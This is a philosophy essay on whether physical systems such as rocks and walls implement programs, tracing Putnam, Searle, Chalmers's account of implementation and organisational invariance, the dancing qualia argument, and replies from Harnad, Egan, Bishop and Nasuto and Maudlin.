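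Searle did not say how to find the pattern. Hilary Putnam, one of the founders of functionalism, had offered a proof two years earlier in an appendix to *Representation and Reality*. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) sets out the proof and tries to refute it.

Putnam begins with automata that have no inputs. His example alternates between two states, A and B, and he argues that any ordinary object, such as a rock, runs it from 12:00 to 12:07. He argues that no ordinary object is ever in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation from its surroundings keeps changing it. So the states the rock passes through in one minute all differ from those of every other minute. We can call the seven groups s1 to s7. Putnam defines *a* as being in s1, s3, s5 or s7, and *b* as being in s2, s4 or s6. The rock then goes through *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*,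 *a*, *b*, *a*. If we pair *a* with A and *b* with B, this is what the automaton's table requires. The method works for any other automaton without inputs.

Chalmers knows of no objective line between natural and unnatural groupings that would rule out counting "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" as a single state, so he does not rely on the objection that this is cheating. We also group states when we describe the relay, since its contact can be on the left at many temperatures and with its atoms in countless arrangements.

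### A rock that seems to count

The parity machine has inputs, so we need to give the rock some. Suppose a light tap with a pencil is a 1 and a step without a tap is a 0. The electrician taps the rock, leaves it alone for a step and taps it again, while the rock passes through four physical states, r0 to r3. Afterwards we pair these states with the parity machine's.

| Step | Input | Rock's state after the step | Paired with |
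|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | r0 | EVEN |
| 1 | 1 | r1 | ODD |
| 2 | 0 | r2 | ODD |
| 3 | 1 | r3 | EVEN |

On this pairing, the rock has done what the relay does with the inputs 1, 0, 1. But we chose the pairing after we knew the inputs, and we cannot infer from it what the rock would have done with others. Suppose the electrician had also tapped the rock at the second step. A parity machine would have returned to EVEN. If the extra tap made no difference to the rock, it would have gone into r2, which we paired with ODD. If the tap did make a difference, the rock would have gone into a new state that we have not paired with anything. We could pair r2 with EVEN to fit the imagined run, but then the pairing would no longer fit the actual one.

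The relay doesn't have this problem, because we paired its two positions with EVEN and ODD before any pulse arrived, and the same pairing works for every possible series of pulses.

### Chalmers's definition

Chalmers builds this difference into his definition of implementation. He writes the rules of a finite-state automaton in the form (S, I) → (S′, O′): in state S with input I, go into state S′ and produce output O′. A physical system implements the automaton if there is a mapping *f* from the system's internal states, inputs and outputs to those of the automaton, such that the following holds for every rule:

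> If the system is in a state *s* with *f*(*s*) = S and receives an input *i* with *f*(*i*) = I, this reliably causes it to enter a state *s*′ with *f*(*s*′) = S′ and to produce an output *o*′ with *f*(*o*′) = O′.

The mapping *f* is a pairing like the one in the table. It can pair many physical states with the same automaton state, as ours pairs both r1 and r2 with ODD. The parity machine has no outputs, so we can ignore the part about *o*′.

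The condition has to hold for *every* rule, including the rule that input 0 leaves EVEN unchanged, which the run 1, 0, 1 never uses. Even without the first tap, the rock would probably have gone from r0 to much the same state, which we paired with ODD. If so, the rock breaks this rule.

The word "if" covers every way the system could come to be in the state, including ways that never occur. "Reliably causes" means that the transition must not depend on the surroundings happening to be right. Putnam's rock fails this requirement even for the transitions it does make, since a slightly different draught or ray of sunlight might have sent it into a different state. Putnam argued that each of the rock's states determines the next, but according to Chalmers, Putnam's argument uses information about the rock's surroundings during the next interval, which the earlier state does not supply.

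Putnam's rock matches only a trace of an automaton, which is the series of states the automaton goes through on one particular run. The automaton also has rules for all the runs that never take place. Chalmers credits Joseph O'Rourke with this way of putting the objection.

Block makes the same criticism of Searle's wall in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*. His example is an exclusive-or gate, a component that outputs 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. We can label one feature of the wall 0 and another 1, then label a feature it has a moment later 1. The wall then appears to have produced the correct output for two different inputs. But it is an exclusive-or gate only if its output would have been 0 had we replaced the input 1 with a 0.

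### Can unused rules matter?

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a claim weaker than Putnam's full conclusion, that over a finite time every open system implements the trace of an automaton's run. Chalmers can accept something close to this, so the question is whether it matters that a rock implements only the trace.

What would have happened on a different run clearly matters to whether the rock is a parity machine, but it is harder to say whether it could matter to a mind. The faulty relay whose contact drifts only when it sits on the left without a pulse does exactly what a sound relay does on the run 1, 0, 1. Suppose a vast machine made of relays is having an experience, and one relay has a fault of this kind that never shows up during the experience. It is hard to believe that the fault could change what the experience is like. Chalmers attributes this difficulty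 to the philosopher Tim Maudlin, who raised it in 1989, and admits that it needs a detailed treatment of its own.

The difficulty suggests that strong AI may be about the wrong property, because running a program depends partly on what would have happened in other circumstances, while an experience seems to depend only on what does happen. That would be a serious problem for strong AI, but it gives us no reason to think that rocks run programs, and whether the relay is a parity machine would still not be a matter of interpretation.

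### A clock, a dial and a strip of paper

After refuting Putnam's proof, Chalmers repairs it by adding a clock and a dial to the rock. The clock goes through a series of different states whatever happens around it. The dial has many possible settings and stays at whichever one it is put in. He thinks most physical objects contain a dial, since marks on a rock will do, and probably most contain a clock.

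Suppose that in an automaton without inputs, states A and B alternate, and so do C and D. If it starts in A, it never reaches C or D, and Putnam's original rock has nothing to pair with them. In a system with a clock and a dial, we can pair the clock's successive states with A, B, A, B and so on when the dial is at 1, and with C, D, C, D when it is at 2. The dial is in fact at 1, so only A and B occur. But if it had been at 2, the system would have reliably alternated between C and D, as the rules for those states require. Chalmers concludes that everything with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without inputs.

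He accepts this result and says it shows that such automata are the wrong tool for describing minds. Each of their states has only one possible successor, so they cannot respond to anything. A wind-up toy could go through a series of states matching those of a person's life, but it could not have done anything else if the world had been different.

Inputs make the construction more difficult, because a clock's state doesn't depend on them. It works again if the system has what Chalmers calls an input memory, which goes into a different state for every possible series of inputs. The second clerk from the discussion of serial machines, who writes every digit on a long strip of paper, has one. Suppose she stops counting the 1s and controlling a lamp, and only copies down the digits. We can still pair every strip that has an even number of 1s with EVEN and every other strip with ODD. Whatever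 is on her strip, adding the next digit produces a strip that we have paired with the correct state. So by Chalmers's definition her strip implements the parity machine, although nobody keeps track of whether the number of 1s is odd or even.

Chalmers gives a more striking example with two automata. One outputs 0 whatever number it receives, while the other does a long calculation to determine whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. If we add a dial and an input memory to something that implements the simple automaton, it also implements the complicated one. Chalmers finds this counterintuitive but says "we are stuck with it". He adds that if minds depended on finite-state automata, two people who behaved alike would also be mentally alike, provided that each carried a video camera to record inputs and a dial in their pocket.

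To construct the mapping in these cases, we have to do the computation that the machine was supposed to do. To know which of the simple system's states to pair with "this number is prime", we would have to work out ourselves which numbers are prime.

### Machines made of parts

Chalmers's solution is to describe machines by their parts. In a combinatorial-state automaton, the overall state is a list of separate component states, and each component has a rule that determines its next state from the current list and the inputs.

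The electrician can build a small one by adding a second relay, with positions LOW and HIGH, that switches only if a pulse arrives while the first relay is in ODD. Together the relays count 1s in cycles of four.

| 1s received | First relay | Second relay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | EVEN | LOW |
| 1 | ODD | LOW |
| 2 | EVEN | HIGH |
| 3 | ODD | HIGH |
| 4 | EVEN | LOW |

We can also describe this device as a finite-state automaton with four states and no parts. A wheel that turns by a quarter each time a pulse arrives would implement that automaton too. But implementing the combinatorial-state automaton requires more. On Chalmers's definition, we must be able to:

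- divide the system's internal state into components, each in its own physical region;
- pair the possible states of each component with the possible states of the matching component of the automaton, and do the same for inputs and outputs;
- show that, for every rule, whenever the system's components and inputs are in states paired with the rule's starting conditions, this reliably causes the component states and outputs that the rule requires.

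Chalmers says that the requirement that the parts vary independently is what excludes false implementations. The two relays meet this requirement, because the electrician can push one contact across with her finger and leave the other where it is, and the next pulse will still have the effect that the rules require. The wheel doesn't meet it, because she can't turn the left half without the right. This is so even if we call the halves separate components and pair their angles with EVEN, ODD, LOW and HIGH so that everything seems to fit.

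It also defeats the simple version of the strip of paper. Suppose each of three components keeps its own record of the inputs. The automaton's rules normally make a component's next state depend on the other components as well, and its own record contains no information about their current states. To include that information, each component would have to record the previous states of all three, so its record would become about three times longer at every step. After 100 steps, the record would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original length. Chalmers points out that the system would soon be larger than the known universe.

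Such a system is still logically possible and would satisfy his definition, although he thinks it should not count as an implementation. He suggests requiring either that a uniform mechanism underlie each transition or that the recorded states be causally relevant to what the system does, but admits that he does not know how to spell out either requirement. So his definition excludes the rock and the wall only if we assume that they lack this absurdly large structure, which is a safe assumption about real walls but leaves the theory unfinished.

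The requirement of separate regions may also exclude too much. Many computers use virtual memory, which stores a value wherever there is free space and keeps a pointer to its current location, so the value has no region of its own. But if we drop the requirement altogether, anything that implements the four-state automaton, including the wheel, also implements the two-component one. Chalmers suggests either a looser condition of independence or a two-stage definition, in which the computer implements a more complex automaton that includes the pointers, but he doesn't choose between them.

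### How unlikely is an accidental match?

To show how demanding the definition is, Chalmers considers an automaton with 1,000 components, each with ten possible values. It has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible overall states, with at least one constraint for each. Each constraint picks out one next state from at least 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possibilities. He concludes that an arbitrary set of physical states has less than one chance in (10¹⁰⁰⁰)^(10¹⁰⁰⁰) of satisfying all the constraints.

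We can check the reasoning on a small scale with the two relays. They have four overall states and two possible inputs, so there are eight constraints, each specifying one of four next states. If we filled in the eight next states at random, we would have a 1 in 4⁸, or 1 in 65,536, chance of getting the right table.

The figure for 1,000 components is less decisive than it looks, because it is the chance that a mapping will succeed if nobody has designed it to, and Putnam designs his mapping after looking at the rock. Accidental success would be just as improbable for an automaton with 10¹⁰⁰⁰ states but no parts or inputs, yet by Chalmers's own argument anything with a suitable clock and dial implements that automaton. The requirement of separate, interacting parts, rather than the size of the number, therefore keeps the wall from running WordStar.

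Chalmers also concedes that nobody can strictly prove that a wall does not meet the requirement, because we do not know what matter is ultimately made of, and every proton might have an infinitely rich internal structure. But he reasonably adds that anyone who thinks walls run every program would need a remarkably strong argument.

### Does running a program require an observer?

Searle expected an answer of this kind. In the same address, he says that a tighter definition, with causal relations among the program's states, could probably exclude the wall. But he thinks this would not solve the deeper problem, because syntax is always relative to an observer.

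The philosopher John Preston distinguishes this argument from the one about the wall and explains why it is more basic. What a thought is about does not depend on an outside observer, so if what a system computes does, computing can never be enough for thought. *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity* (1996) explains that this argument also differs from the one with three premises. Searle had previously claimed that a machine's symbols do not determine what they mean, and he now doubts whether anything about the machine determines that it has symbols.

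Searle compares computers to chairs. An object found in nature might have the shape of a chair, but it would not be *functioning* as a chair unless someone used it or regarded it as one. Similarly, he admits that we might discover a pattern of events in his brain with the same structure as a run of the text editor vi, but he denies that his brain would therefore be computing, because computing also requires an agent to give the pattern a computational interpretation.

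This admission gives Searle's critics most of what they need. If the pattern includes how each state depends on the others and on the inputs, it is what Chalmers means by an implementation. Supporters of strong AI can then say that any system with the right pattern has a mind, whether or not anyone interprets it. Searle can reserve the word "computing" for systems that someone interprets, but then his argument that computation depends on an observer would not apply to their thesis.

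Searle might answer that someone still has to choose the mapping. But Chalmers's definition requires only that a suitable mapping exists, not that anyone has thought of it. Similarly, it is a fact whether two people in a room share a birthday, even if nobody has checked.

In a related argument, Searle claims that nothing in a computer's circuit makes its steps operations on 0s and 1s unless someone outside interprets them that way. He is objecting to Dennett and others, who explain an intelligent ability by dividing it into simpler ones. On their account, a computer multiplies 6 by 8 by adding 6s, it adds by operating on binary digits, and at the bottom it only performs steps such as printing a 0 or erasing a 1. Searle says that if no interpreter were needed, we might as well ask how a nail computes the distance it has to travel into a board.

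He is right that the relay does not contain a 0. But to be a parity machine, it needs only two states, with each pulse switching it from one to the other, and it has those whatever we call them. As for the nail, Chalmers accepts that every physical system implements some computation, such as the trivial one with a single state. He says that digestion also implements computations, but that this is not what makes it digestion. Strong AI makes the stronger claim that a system has a mind because of the computation it implements.

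### What an observer can choose

Some of what a system computes depends on how we choose to label its physical states. Block describes a gate that outputs 4 volts if both of its inputs are at 4 volts, and 7 volts otherwise. If we call 4 volts "1" and 7 volts "0", it is an AND gate, whose output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, but if we swap the labels, it is an OR gate, whose output is 1 when at least one input is 1. Both descriptions fit the same voltages, so no measurement will show which gate it really is.

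However, the choice here is between names, and renaming EVEN and ODD did not change the parity program either. We cannot choose whether the gate outputs 4 volts when both inputs are at 4 volts. Block concludes that what a device computes is only partly up to us, and that no interpretation will turn a rock into an exclusive-or gate.

An observer can also choose which parts of a system to describe and in how much detail. Our pair of relays counts in fours, but the first relay on its own is still a parity machine. Chalmers says his computer is running the text editor EMACS and a clock program at the same time, and he accepts that implementation is "interest-relative" to this very limited extent. These descriptions can all be true together, so choosing one does not make any of them less factual.

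If one object can run two programs, each of which is enough for a mind, strong AI has the odd consequence that the object should have two minds. Chalmers accepts this and suggests that a mind belongs to a physical system together with a particular automaton, not to the system alone.

Other critics argue, without relying on combinatorial-state automata, that syntax is not observer-relative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Haugeland replied in 2002 that complex symbols require specified processes of writing and reading. A computer has circuits that put a pattern into a memory cell and later retrieve it, whereas nothing retrieves a pattern from the molecules of a wall. Rey pointed out the same year that a property need not depend on an observer just because physics does not define it. Searle's own claim that hearts intrinsically pump blood supports Rey, because "pump" is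 not a term of fundamental physics.

Thompson (1997), in *Symbol Grounding*, argues that syntactic properties can be high-level features of physical interactions that are not themselves syntactic. The example is DNA, in which groups of three chemical units specify which amino acids a cell puts into its proteins. Cells were responding to the order of these units long before there were any biologists. Even if biologists only talk *as if* DNA contained symbols, as Searle could say, the differences that the order makes do not depend on how anyone talks, and an implementation requires only differences of that kind.

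### Too much structure, or the wrong kind?

In 2011 and 2012, the *Journal of Cognitive Science* published a symposium on Chalmers's 1993 paper, with twelve responses. Matthias Scheutz, Mark Sprevak and Colin Klein were among those who examined his account of implementation. Curtis Brown argued that the combinatorial-state automaton is too powerful to be a model of computation, because it can do any computation in a single step.

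Multiplication illustrates Brown's point. A program normally multiplies two long numbers through many small operations. But Chalmers allows the next state of each component to depend on the entire current state. We can therefore define an automaton in which some components hold the digits of two numbers and others hold the digits of their product at the next step, without having to specify how the product is computed. If an automaton has infinitely many components, its rules could even contain an infinite amount of information, and Chalmers acknowledges that such automata need extra restrictions.

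The objection is a good one if the combinatorial-state automaton is meant as an account of what computation is, but it does less damage to the reply to Searle. A device implements that automaton if and only if its parts really affect one another in such a way that the product appears at the next step. Chalmers mainly needs a way to describe causal organisation, and he can describe an ordinary computer with rules in which each component depends on only a few others. When the journal published his paper, he wrote that he was still largely sympathetic to its views in broad outline.

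Egan (2012), in *Metaphysics and Computational Cognitive Science*, grants for the sake of argument that Chalmers has excluded the rock and the wall, but doubts that cognitive science needs his account. Theories in cognitive science usually explain an ability by specifying the mathematical function a system computes. For example, according to one theory, a desert ant finds its way home after foraging by computing the direction and distance of its nest from its current position. The theory does not list hundreds of components and their possible values, and Egan argues that redescribing such theories in terms of combinatorial-state automata would add structure they don't have.

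Egan also thinks that scientists could accept a few absurd implementations. Researchers start with something that can find its way home or see edges and ask how it does so, rather than starting with a program and searching for things that run it. Nobody has seen a rock do either. Even if microscopic changes in a rock happened to mirror addition, people could not use it as a calculator because they cannot detect those changes, though Egan jokes that God could.

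This is a convincing account of how scientists choose their explanations. But an absurd implementation could still be a counterexample to strong AI, even if no scientist had reason to mention it. Egan's appeal to use helps with Searle's question about who uses the brain's computations. The user can be another process in the nervous system that responds to some changes in its neighbours and not to others, so it need not be a little person inside the head.

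The mechanistic account of computation, which the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini has done most to develop, also requires more than matching states. It holds that a system computes only if it is a mechanism with the *function* of processing its inputs according to a rule that does not depend on what the inputs are made of. The relay in a parking meter has such a function, unlike a rock. Marcin Miłkowski defended a mechanistic view in the symposium. In *The Physical Signature of Computation* (2024), Neal Anderson and Piccinini propose a "robust mapping account", which puts stricter conditions on the mapping itself.

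Appealing to functions explains how a physical system can make mistakes, which were a problem for the idea that a symbol means whatever it causes. A relay that sticks is failing to perform its function, while a rock has no function and so cannot fail in this way. But the appeal creates a difficulty for strong AI, because a thing's causal pattern may not determine its function. If lightning happened to fuse scrap metal into a perfect copy of the parking-meter relay, the copy would switch with every pulse but would have no function. It would still be a parity machine on Chalmers's definition. If computing requires a function, however, it would not be one until someone found a use for it, and a copy of a thinking computer formed the same way would not yet be running the program that was supposed to give it a mind.

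## Is the right causal organisation enough for a mind?

Even if running a certain program is a plain physical fact about a machine, that does not show that the machine has a mind. The implementation objection shows at most that Searle's three premises leave a gap. Supporters of strong AI still need their own argument that it is true.

Chalmers argues for what he calls the thesis of computational sufficiency, which states that the right kind of computational structure is enough for having a mind. He bases his argument on what happens inside the system. People often defend the thesis by pointing to behaviour, since a machine running the right program would behave as a person does. Chalmers considers this a weak foundation because a machine without a mind might produce the right answers by looking them up in a gigantic table, and two systems that behave alike could still differ mentally.

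### What survives a change of parts

A system's causal topology is the pattern of interaction among its parts, regardless of what the parts are made of or how they affect one another. Chalmers calls a property an organisational invariant if a system keeps it under every change that preserves the causal topology. Such changes can include moving the system, stretching it, or replacing its small parts with others that do the same job. The electrician could rebuild her pair of relays with air pistons instead of electromagnets. The device would still count in fours as long as each piston responded to the pulses and to the other piston as the relays did, so counting in fours is an organisational invariant.

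Chalmers stresses that most properties depend on more than the pattern in which a system's parts interact. Flying depends on height, so an aeroplane moved from the sky to the ground is no longer flying, even if its parts go on interacting in the same pattern. Digestion depends on chemistry, so if we gradually replace the parts of a digestive system with pieces of metal that interact in the same pattern, eventually nothing in it will break down food. Being a tube of toothpaste depends on both shape and chemistry, so a tube of toothpaste stops being one if we squash it into a sphere or fill it with peanut butter.

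Chalmers claims that minds are like the counter. We can set out his argument in four steps:

1. A brain's mental properties are organisational invariants, apart from whatever its environment contributes to them.
2. A combinatorial-state automaton can specify the brain's causal topology.
3. Anything that implements this automaton has the same causal topology as the brain.
4. Therefore, anything that implements it has the brain's mental properties, apart from the environment's contribution.

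Step 3 follows from Chalmers's definition of implementation, which requires separate physical parts that affect one another as the automaton's rules specify. To carry out step 2, we would list the brain's parts, perhaps one for each neuron, and write a rule for how each part's next state depends on the others.

Step 2 works only if each part has a finite number of states that matter to the rest of the brain. Voltages in neurons vary continuously, but Chalmers points out that brains are also noisy, so thinking is unlikely to depend on the tenth decimal place of a voltage. An automaton that simulated a woman's brain but ignored such differences might not say exactly what she would have said, but it would say something she might have said if the noise had been slightly different. The physicist Roger Penrose speculated that the brain relies on effects of quantum gravity that no computer can reproduce.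 Chalmers replies that nothing in current physics supports this. Step 2 could still be false, but Searle does not contest it, since he is willing to grant that a computer could simulate everything a brain does.

The dispute is therefore about step 1. Chalmers defends it by dividing mental properties into two kinds. Psychological properties, such as learning and believing, concern what a mind does. He thinks we define them by their causal roles. For example, we might define a memory as a state that an experience leaves behind and that affects later behaviour. If he is right, two systems with the same causal topology must share these properties. Phenomenal properties concern what it is like to be in a mental state, such as how a toothache feels, and causal roles do not seem to capture that.

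Searle (1997), in *Consciousness & the Philosophers*, a review of Chalmers's *The Conscious Mind*, refuses to separate the two kinds. He denies that "pain" has a sense that leaves out the feeling, and he holds that only a system capable of consciousness can have any psychology. On his view, a machine does not believe anything merely because its states have the causal roles of beliefs. So to persuade Searle of step 1, Chalmers has to show that conscious experience is an organisational invariant.

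### Dancing qualia

Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks. Chalmers's dancing qualia argument assumes that two systems with the same causal organisation can have different experiences, and tries to derive an absurd result from that assumption.

Suppose a woman looks at a ripe tomato and experiences red. If the assumption is true, a silicon system with the same causal topology as her brain could experience blue instead. We could turn her brain into that system gradually, by replacing neurons with chips that send the same signals in response to the same inputs. If we did this in a dozen steps, each replacing less than a tenth of her brain, at least one step would have to change her experience by an amount large enough to see, because a dozen differences too small to see would not add up to the difference between red and blue.

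At the step where the visible change occurs, we keep the neural circuit that is due for replacement and install the silicon circuit next to it. A switch connects one or the other to the rest of her brain. She experiences red when the neurons are connected and blue when the chips are. Flipping the switch back and forth makes the two colours "dance" before her.

Yet she will show no sign of noticing. The chips do exactly what the neurons did, so the rest of her brain receives the same signals whichever way we set the switch. She will keep saying that the tomato looks red, and if we ask whether anything has changed, she will say no. Even if she somehow had the thought that something strange had just happened, it could not affect anything she said or did. Chalmers finds it absurd that her experience could keep changing so dramatically without her being able to notice. He concludes that the assumption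 is false, and that systems with the same causal topology have the same experiences.

Chalmers's argument depends almost entirely on the claim that if your experience changes, you can notice the change in a way that makes some causal difference. The fact that people often miss changes they are not attending to is no objection, because the woman may be staring at the tomato and waiting for us to flip the switch, with her attention and memory working normally.

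If the argument succeeds, it establishes a law of nature, not a truth of logic. In a further response to Searle, Chalmers says that a being with our functional organisation but no consciousness is logically possible, although the laws of our world rule it out. Such a law is weaker than strong AI as Melnyk understands it, which is a claim about every possible machine. The law would still contradict Searle, because nobody could build a machine that ran the right program and lacked a mind.

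A law of this kind is also compatible with premise 3, which Searle presents as a conceptual truth. The idea of manipulating symbols may not imply meaning, but the idea of a firing neuron does not imply an experience of red either, and Searle agrees that neurons produce such experiences.

### Could she notice and be unable to say so?

Searle had already imagined a case like the woman's in 1992, when he asked readers to picture silicon chips replacing their brains, keeping their behaviour the same but leaving them without consciousness. In the review, he accuses Chalmers of begging the question. He asks us to imagine a robot that behaves as if it were conscious but has nothing like the brain processes that cause consciousness, and he says that nothing in Chalmers's argument rules out such a robot.

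Chalmers protested in a letter that Searle had left out the actual argument, and the magazine printed the letter with Searle's answer as *'Consciousness and the Philosophers'* (Chalmers and Searle, 1997). Searle's answer identifies the weak point more precisely. He objects that Chalmers uses "notice" for a process that need not be conscious, such as the one that leads someone to say "that looks different". In this sense the woman trivially does not notice, because we chose chips that would leave her behaviour unchanged. Chalmers needs to show that she would not notice *consciously*, and Searle thinks Chalmers has merely assumed this.

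Searle could say that the woman consciously notices the change but cannot express it, and that she keeps saying the tomato is red against her will. Chalmers replies that this would require a bizarre and arbitrary law connecting physical states with beliefs. This reply is particularly effective against Searle, who thinks that neurons cause our conscious thoughts. More than nine tenths of her brain is the same in both positions of the switch, and every neuron in that part fires in the same way. It is hard to see why those neurons would cause alarm in one position and calm in the other.

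Searle could instead say that she does not notice the change. She sees blue but sincerely believes that the tomato looks just as it did a moment ago. This is not a contradiction, and Searle is right that Chalmers has not proved it impossible. But it implies that a careful, attentive person could be completely wrong about whether her current experience was changing. Chalmers has good reason to think this less plausible than organisational invariance, though a reader already sure that silicon cannot be conscious may disagree.

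Searle's other objection in the review is about patients with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease. Some are so completely paralysed that doctors take them to be unconscious, although they are fully awake. Searle says that these patients have the same functional organisation as unconscious people but different experiences. Chalmers answers that only their *behaviour* is the same. Much happens in their brains that does not happen in an unconscious person's, and functional organisation includes these internal processes. Chalmers is clearly right about this. Likewise, if we cut the wire to the electrician's lamp, the lamp stays dark, but the relay still switches with every pulse.

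Searle adds that even a perfect match between organisation and experience would not explain experience, because we would still want to know how the organisation produces it. This is true, and Chalmers does not claim to have explained how, but the objection does not count against computational sufficiency. We can have good evidence that one thing is enough for another before we know why. Searle himself says that we know brains cause consciousness, although we do not yet know in detail how.

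### Furnaces, planets and hearts

A more familiar objection is that a computer model of a mind would only simulate thinking, just as a model of a hurricane produces no real wind. Chalmers answers that a well-designed simulation reproduces the causal topology of the system it simulates, and so has all of that system's organisational invariants. Being a hurricane is not an organisational invariant, because a hurricane has to involve wind and air. If having a mind is one, then a simulated mind is a real mind. The hurricane comparison therefore cannot settle the question by itself, because it persuades only those who already think that minds depend on their material as hurricanes do.

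Harnad (2012), in *The Causal Topography of Cognition*, argues that Chalmers has confused two ways of having a causal structure. The equation x² + y² = r² captures the structure of a circle exactly, but it is not round. Similarly, a computer model of the solar system captures how the planets attract one another, but nothing in the computer orbits anything. Harnad agrees that the computer is a physical system with its own causal structure, but he says this is the structure of hardware carrying out an algorithm, which is the wrong one for a planet. The model "mirrors" the planets only in the sense that we can systematically interpret its symbols as standing for them.

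The equation is a poor comparison because it does nothing, while a running model has parts whose states change one another. The model of the solar system is a better comparison, and Chalmers can accept it, since moving through space is not an organisational invariant. Harnad also claims that the computer shares the planets' structure only under an interpretation. This raises a question about particular machines, namely whether ordinary computers have the causal topology that their programs describe. Even if they don't, a machine with one chip for each neuron could have the brain's topology, and Chalmers's argument about experience would apply to it.

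Harnad suggests that people find simulated minds more believable than simulated furnaces because a feeling can be observed only by whoever has it. Anyone can check whether a furnace heats the house, or whether an artificial heart pumps blood. A plastic heart does, and a computer-simulated one does not. With minds, we see the same behaviour from the outside whether the mind is real or simulated, so we conclude that the simulation is missing nothing.

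Harnad thinks Chalmers's dancing qualia argument exploits the fact that only the person who has a feeling can observe it. If we could switch between real planets and a model of them, we would see the motion stop. If feeling, like motion, depends on particular physical processes, flipping the switch in a woman's brain might stop her feeling just as completely, but only she could know, and Chalmers has stipulated that she must go on behaving as before. Harnad says that Chalmers shows only "that you get out of a premise what you put into it". The difference could be as great as that between day and night, and the woman would still say "I am feeling", truthfully before the switch and falsely after it.

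This version avoids the oddest feature of the tomato case, because if all experience stops when we connect the chips, nobody is left to be wrong about the colour of a tomato. However, we have replaced less than a tenth of the woman's brain. Harnad would have to accept either that such a small change ended her conscious life while nearly all of her neurons went on firing as before, or that her experience faded over many steps. If it faded, at some stage she would have only a faint experience of red and sincerely describe it as vivid. Chalmers has a companion argument, called fading qualia, about cases like this.

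Harnad has nonetheless shown that no observation of the woman could distinguish Chalmers's prediction from his own. The argument therefore depends on how much error about our own experience we are willing to believe possible, rather than on evidence. Harnad leaves open that a synthetic device might feel. He thinks the most likely design would combine computation with other physical processes, including the sensing and moving that he believes the brain does "through and through".

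### Does a mind need a metabolism?

Bishop and Nasuto propose a test for telling a simulation from the real thing, which is that to instantiate a process is to *be* that physical process. A storm consists of moving moisture and differences in pressure, while a weather simulation consists of voltages in silicon. A more detailed simulation is no closer to being a storm, because it is still a different physical process that is *about* storms.

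The test must require a process of the same *kind* rather than a physically identical one, because no two storms are physically identical, and an artificial heart really pumps although it contains no muscle. For minds, Chalmers and his critics disagree about which differences matter to the kind. If minds are kinds of causal organisation, a silicon system with the right organisation passes the test.

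Bishop and Nasuto hold that the kind of causal organisation consciousness depends on is metabolism, the chemical activity by which a living thing produces and repairs its own parts. A cell makes the molecular machinery that keeps it going, whereas a robot needs engineers to build and maintain it. On their view, things matter to an organism because it can fail to keep itself alive. They see hunger as the condition of a body that needs food to survive, and not only as a state that causes a search for food.

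Nasuto and colleagues built a robot controlled by a culture of living rat neurons. The neurons received signals from the robot's sensors and sent commands to its motors, but the robot showed no sign of agency or understanding. Bishop and Nasuto conclude from this that living tissue is not enough for a mind without the metabolic organisation of a whole organism. But neurons growing in a dish also lack the causal organisation of a rat's brain, so Chalmers would have predicted the same result.

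The paper also answers a recent defence of computationalism by Kanai (2026). Kanai distinguishes the labels that observers put on a system's states, such as calling a voltage "1", from the mechanism, which is the way the voltages constrain one another. He argues that only the labels depend on an observer. He suggests that consciousness depends on the mechanism, a view close to Chalmers's.

Bishop and Nasuto agree that the causal relations in any particular system are real, but they reply that "the right organisation" picks out a class of systems, that such a class is abstract, and that someone has to decide which systems belong to it. Their reply resembles Searle's 2010 argument about what all implementations of a program have in common, and has the same weakness. "Having a metabolism" also picks out a class, which includes bacteria, oak trees and people. If belonging to a class made a property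 too abstract to matter, metabolism would be too abstract as well.

A better reply is that two systems could have the same causal pattern although only one of them had anything at stake. The chips in the woman's head do not produce or repair themselves as her neurons did. But her case raises a problem for this reply too. Bishop and Nasuto use work by the biologist Robert Rosen and his student Aloisius Louie to argue that the self-producing organisation of living things is all-or-nothing, so that no gradual addition of mechanical parts can create it. If it is all-or-nothing, she should lose it at some step as we replace her neurons, and her conscious life should end there while she carries on talking about the tomato. Bishop and Nasuto could say that her brain tolerates a few chips as her body would tolerate a pacemaker, but then they would need to explain how many chips are too many, and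 why.

Bishop and Nasuto also discuss Ron Chrisley's suggestion that computation could be part of what makes a system conscious without being enough by itself. He compares it to a McLaren in a Formula One race, which cannot win without a good driver and pit crew but may be indispensable to a winning team. Bishop and Nasuto answer that only the physical processes contribute anything, and that calling them computation adds nothing. If Kanai is right about mechanisms, however, the way those processes depend on one another is part of what they contribute. Chrisley's suggestion would not support strong AI in any case, since it gives up the claim that the program is enough.

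### A machine that hardly moves

The objections so far come from people who think causal organisation leaves something out. Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, instead develops the difficulty about unused rules, which is that running a program depends partly on what would have happened on other runs, while an experience seems to depend only on what actually happens.

Suppose that any machine running a certain program on a certain input would have a toothache. Maudlin imagines such a machine, Klara, a Turing machine whose tape is a row of water troughs, each either full or empty. He works out which troughs Klara visits during the run that is supposed to produce the toothache, and what it does to each. He then designs a second machine, Olympia, to go through the same run with as little activity as possible.

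- **The arm.** Maudlin puts the troughs in the order in which Klara visits them, and joins troughs by a pipe if they have to serve as the same place on the tape. A mechanical arm travels along the row, filling and emptying the troughs exactly as Klara would.
- **The copies.** Next to the troughs stand many copies of Klara, one for each step of the run. A block of wood between its gears keeps each copy frozen in the state that Klara would be in at that step.
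- **The floats.** Each trough has a float, connected by a chain to the block in the matching copy. If the water level is different from what it should be on this run, the float moves when the arm arrives and pulls out the block. The copy then takes over and the arm stops.

The arm alone does not run Klara's program. Like a player piano, it makes the same movements whatever is in the troughs. But the complete machine, Olympia, responds correctly to every possible tape, so it does run the program. When Olympia starts with the original input, though, none of the copies ever moves. The floats stay where they are, the chains hang slack, and only the arm and a few latches move.

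Suppose that someone slips a thin piece of metal between the gears of every copy, so that the metal doesn't touch the gears. If a float pulled out a block, that copy would jam. On the original input no float moves, so the metal never touches anything. But Olympia no longer runs the program, because it would respond wrongly to other inputs.

| | Arm alone | Arm with working copies | Arm with jammed copies |
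|---|---|---|---|
| Activity on the original input | Arm moves | Arm moves | Arm moves |
| Response to other inputs | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Runs the program | No | Yes | No |
| Has a toothache, if that depends on the program | No | Yes | No |

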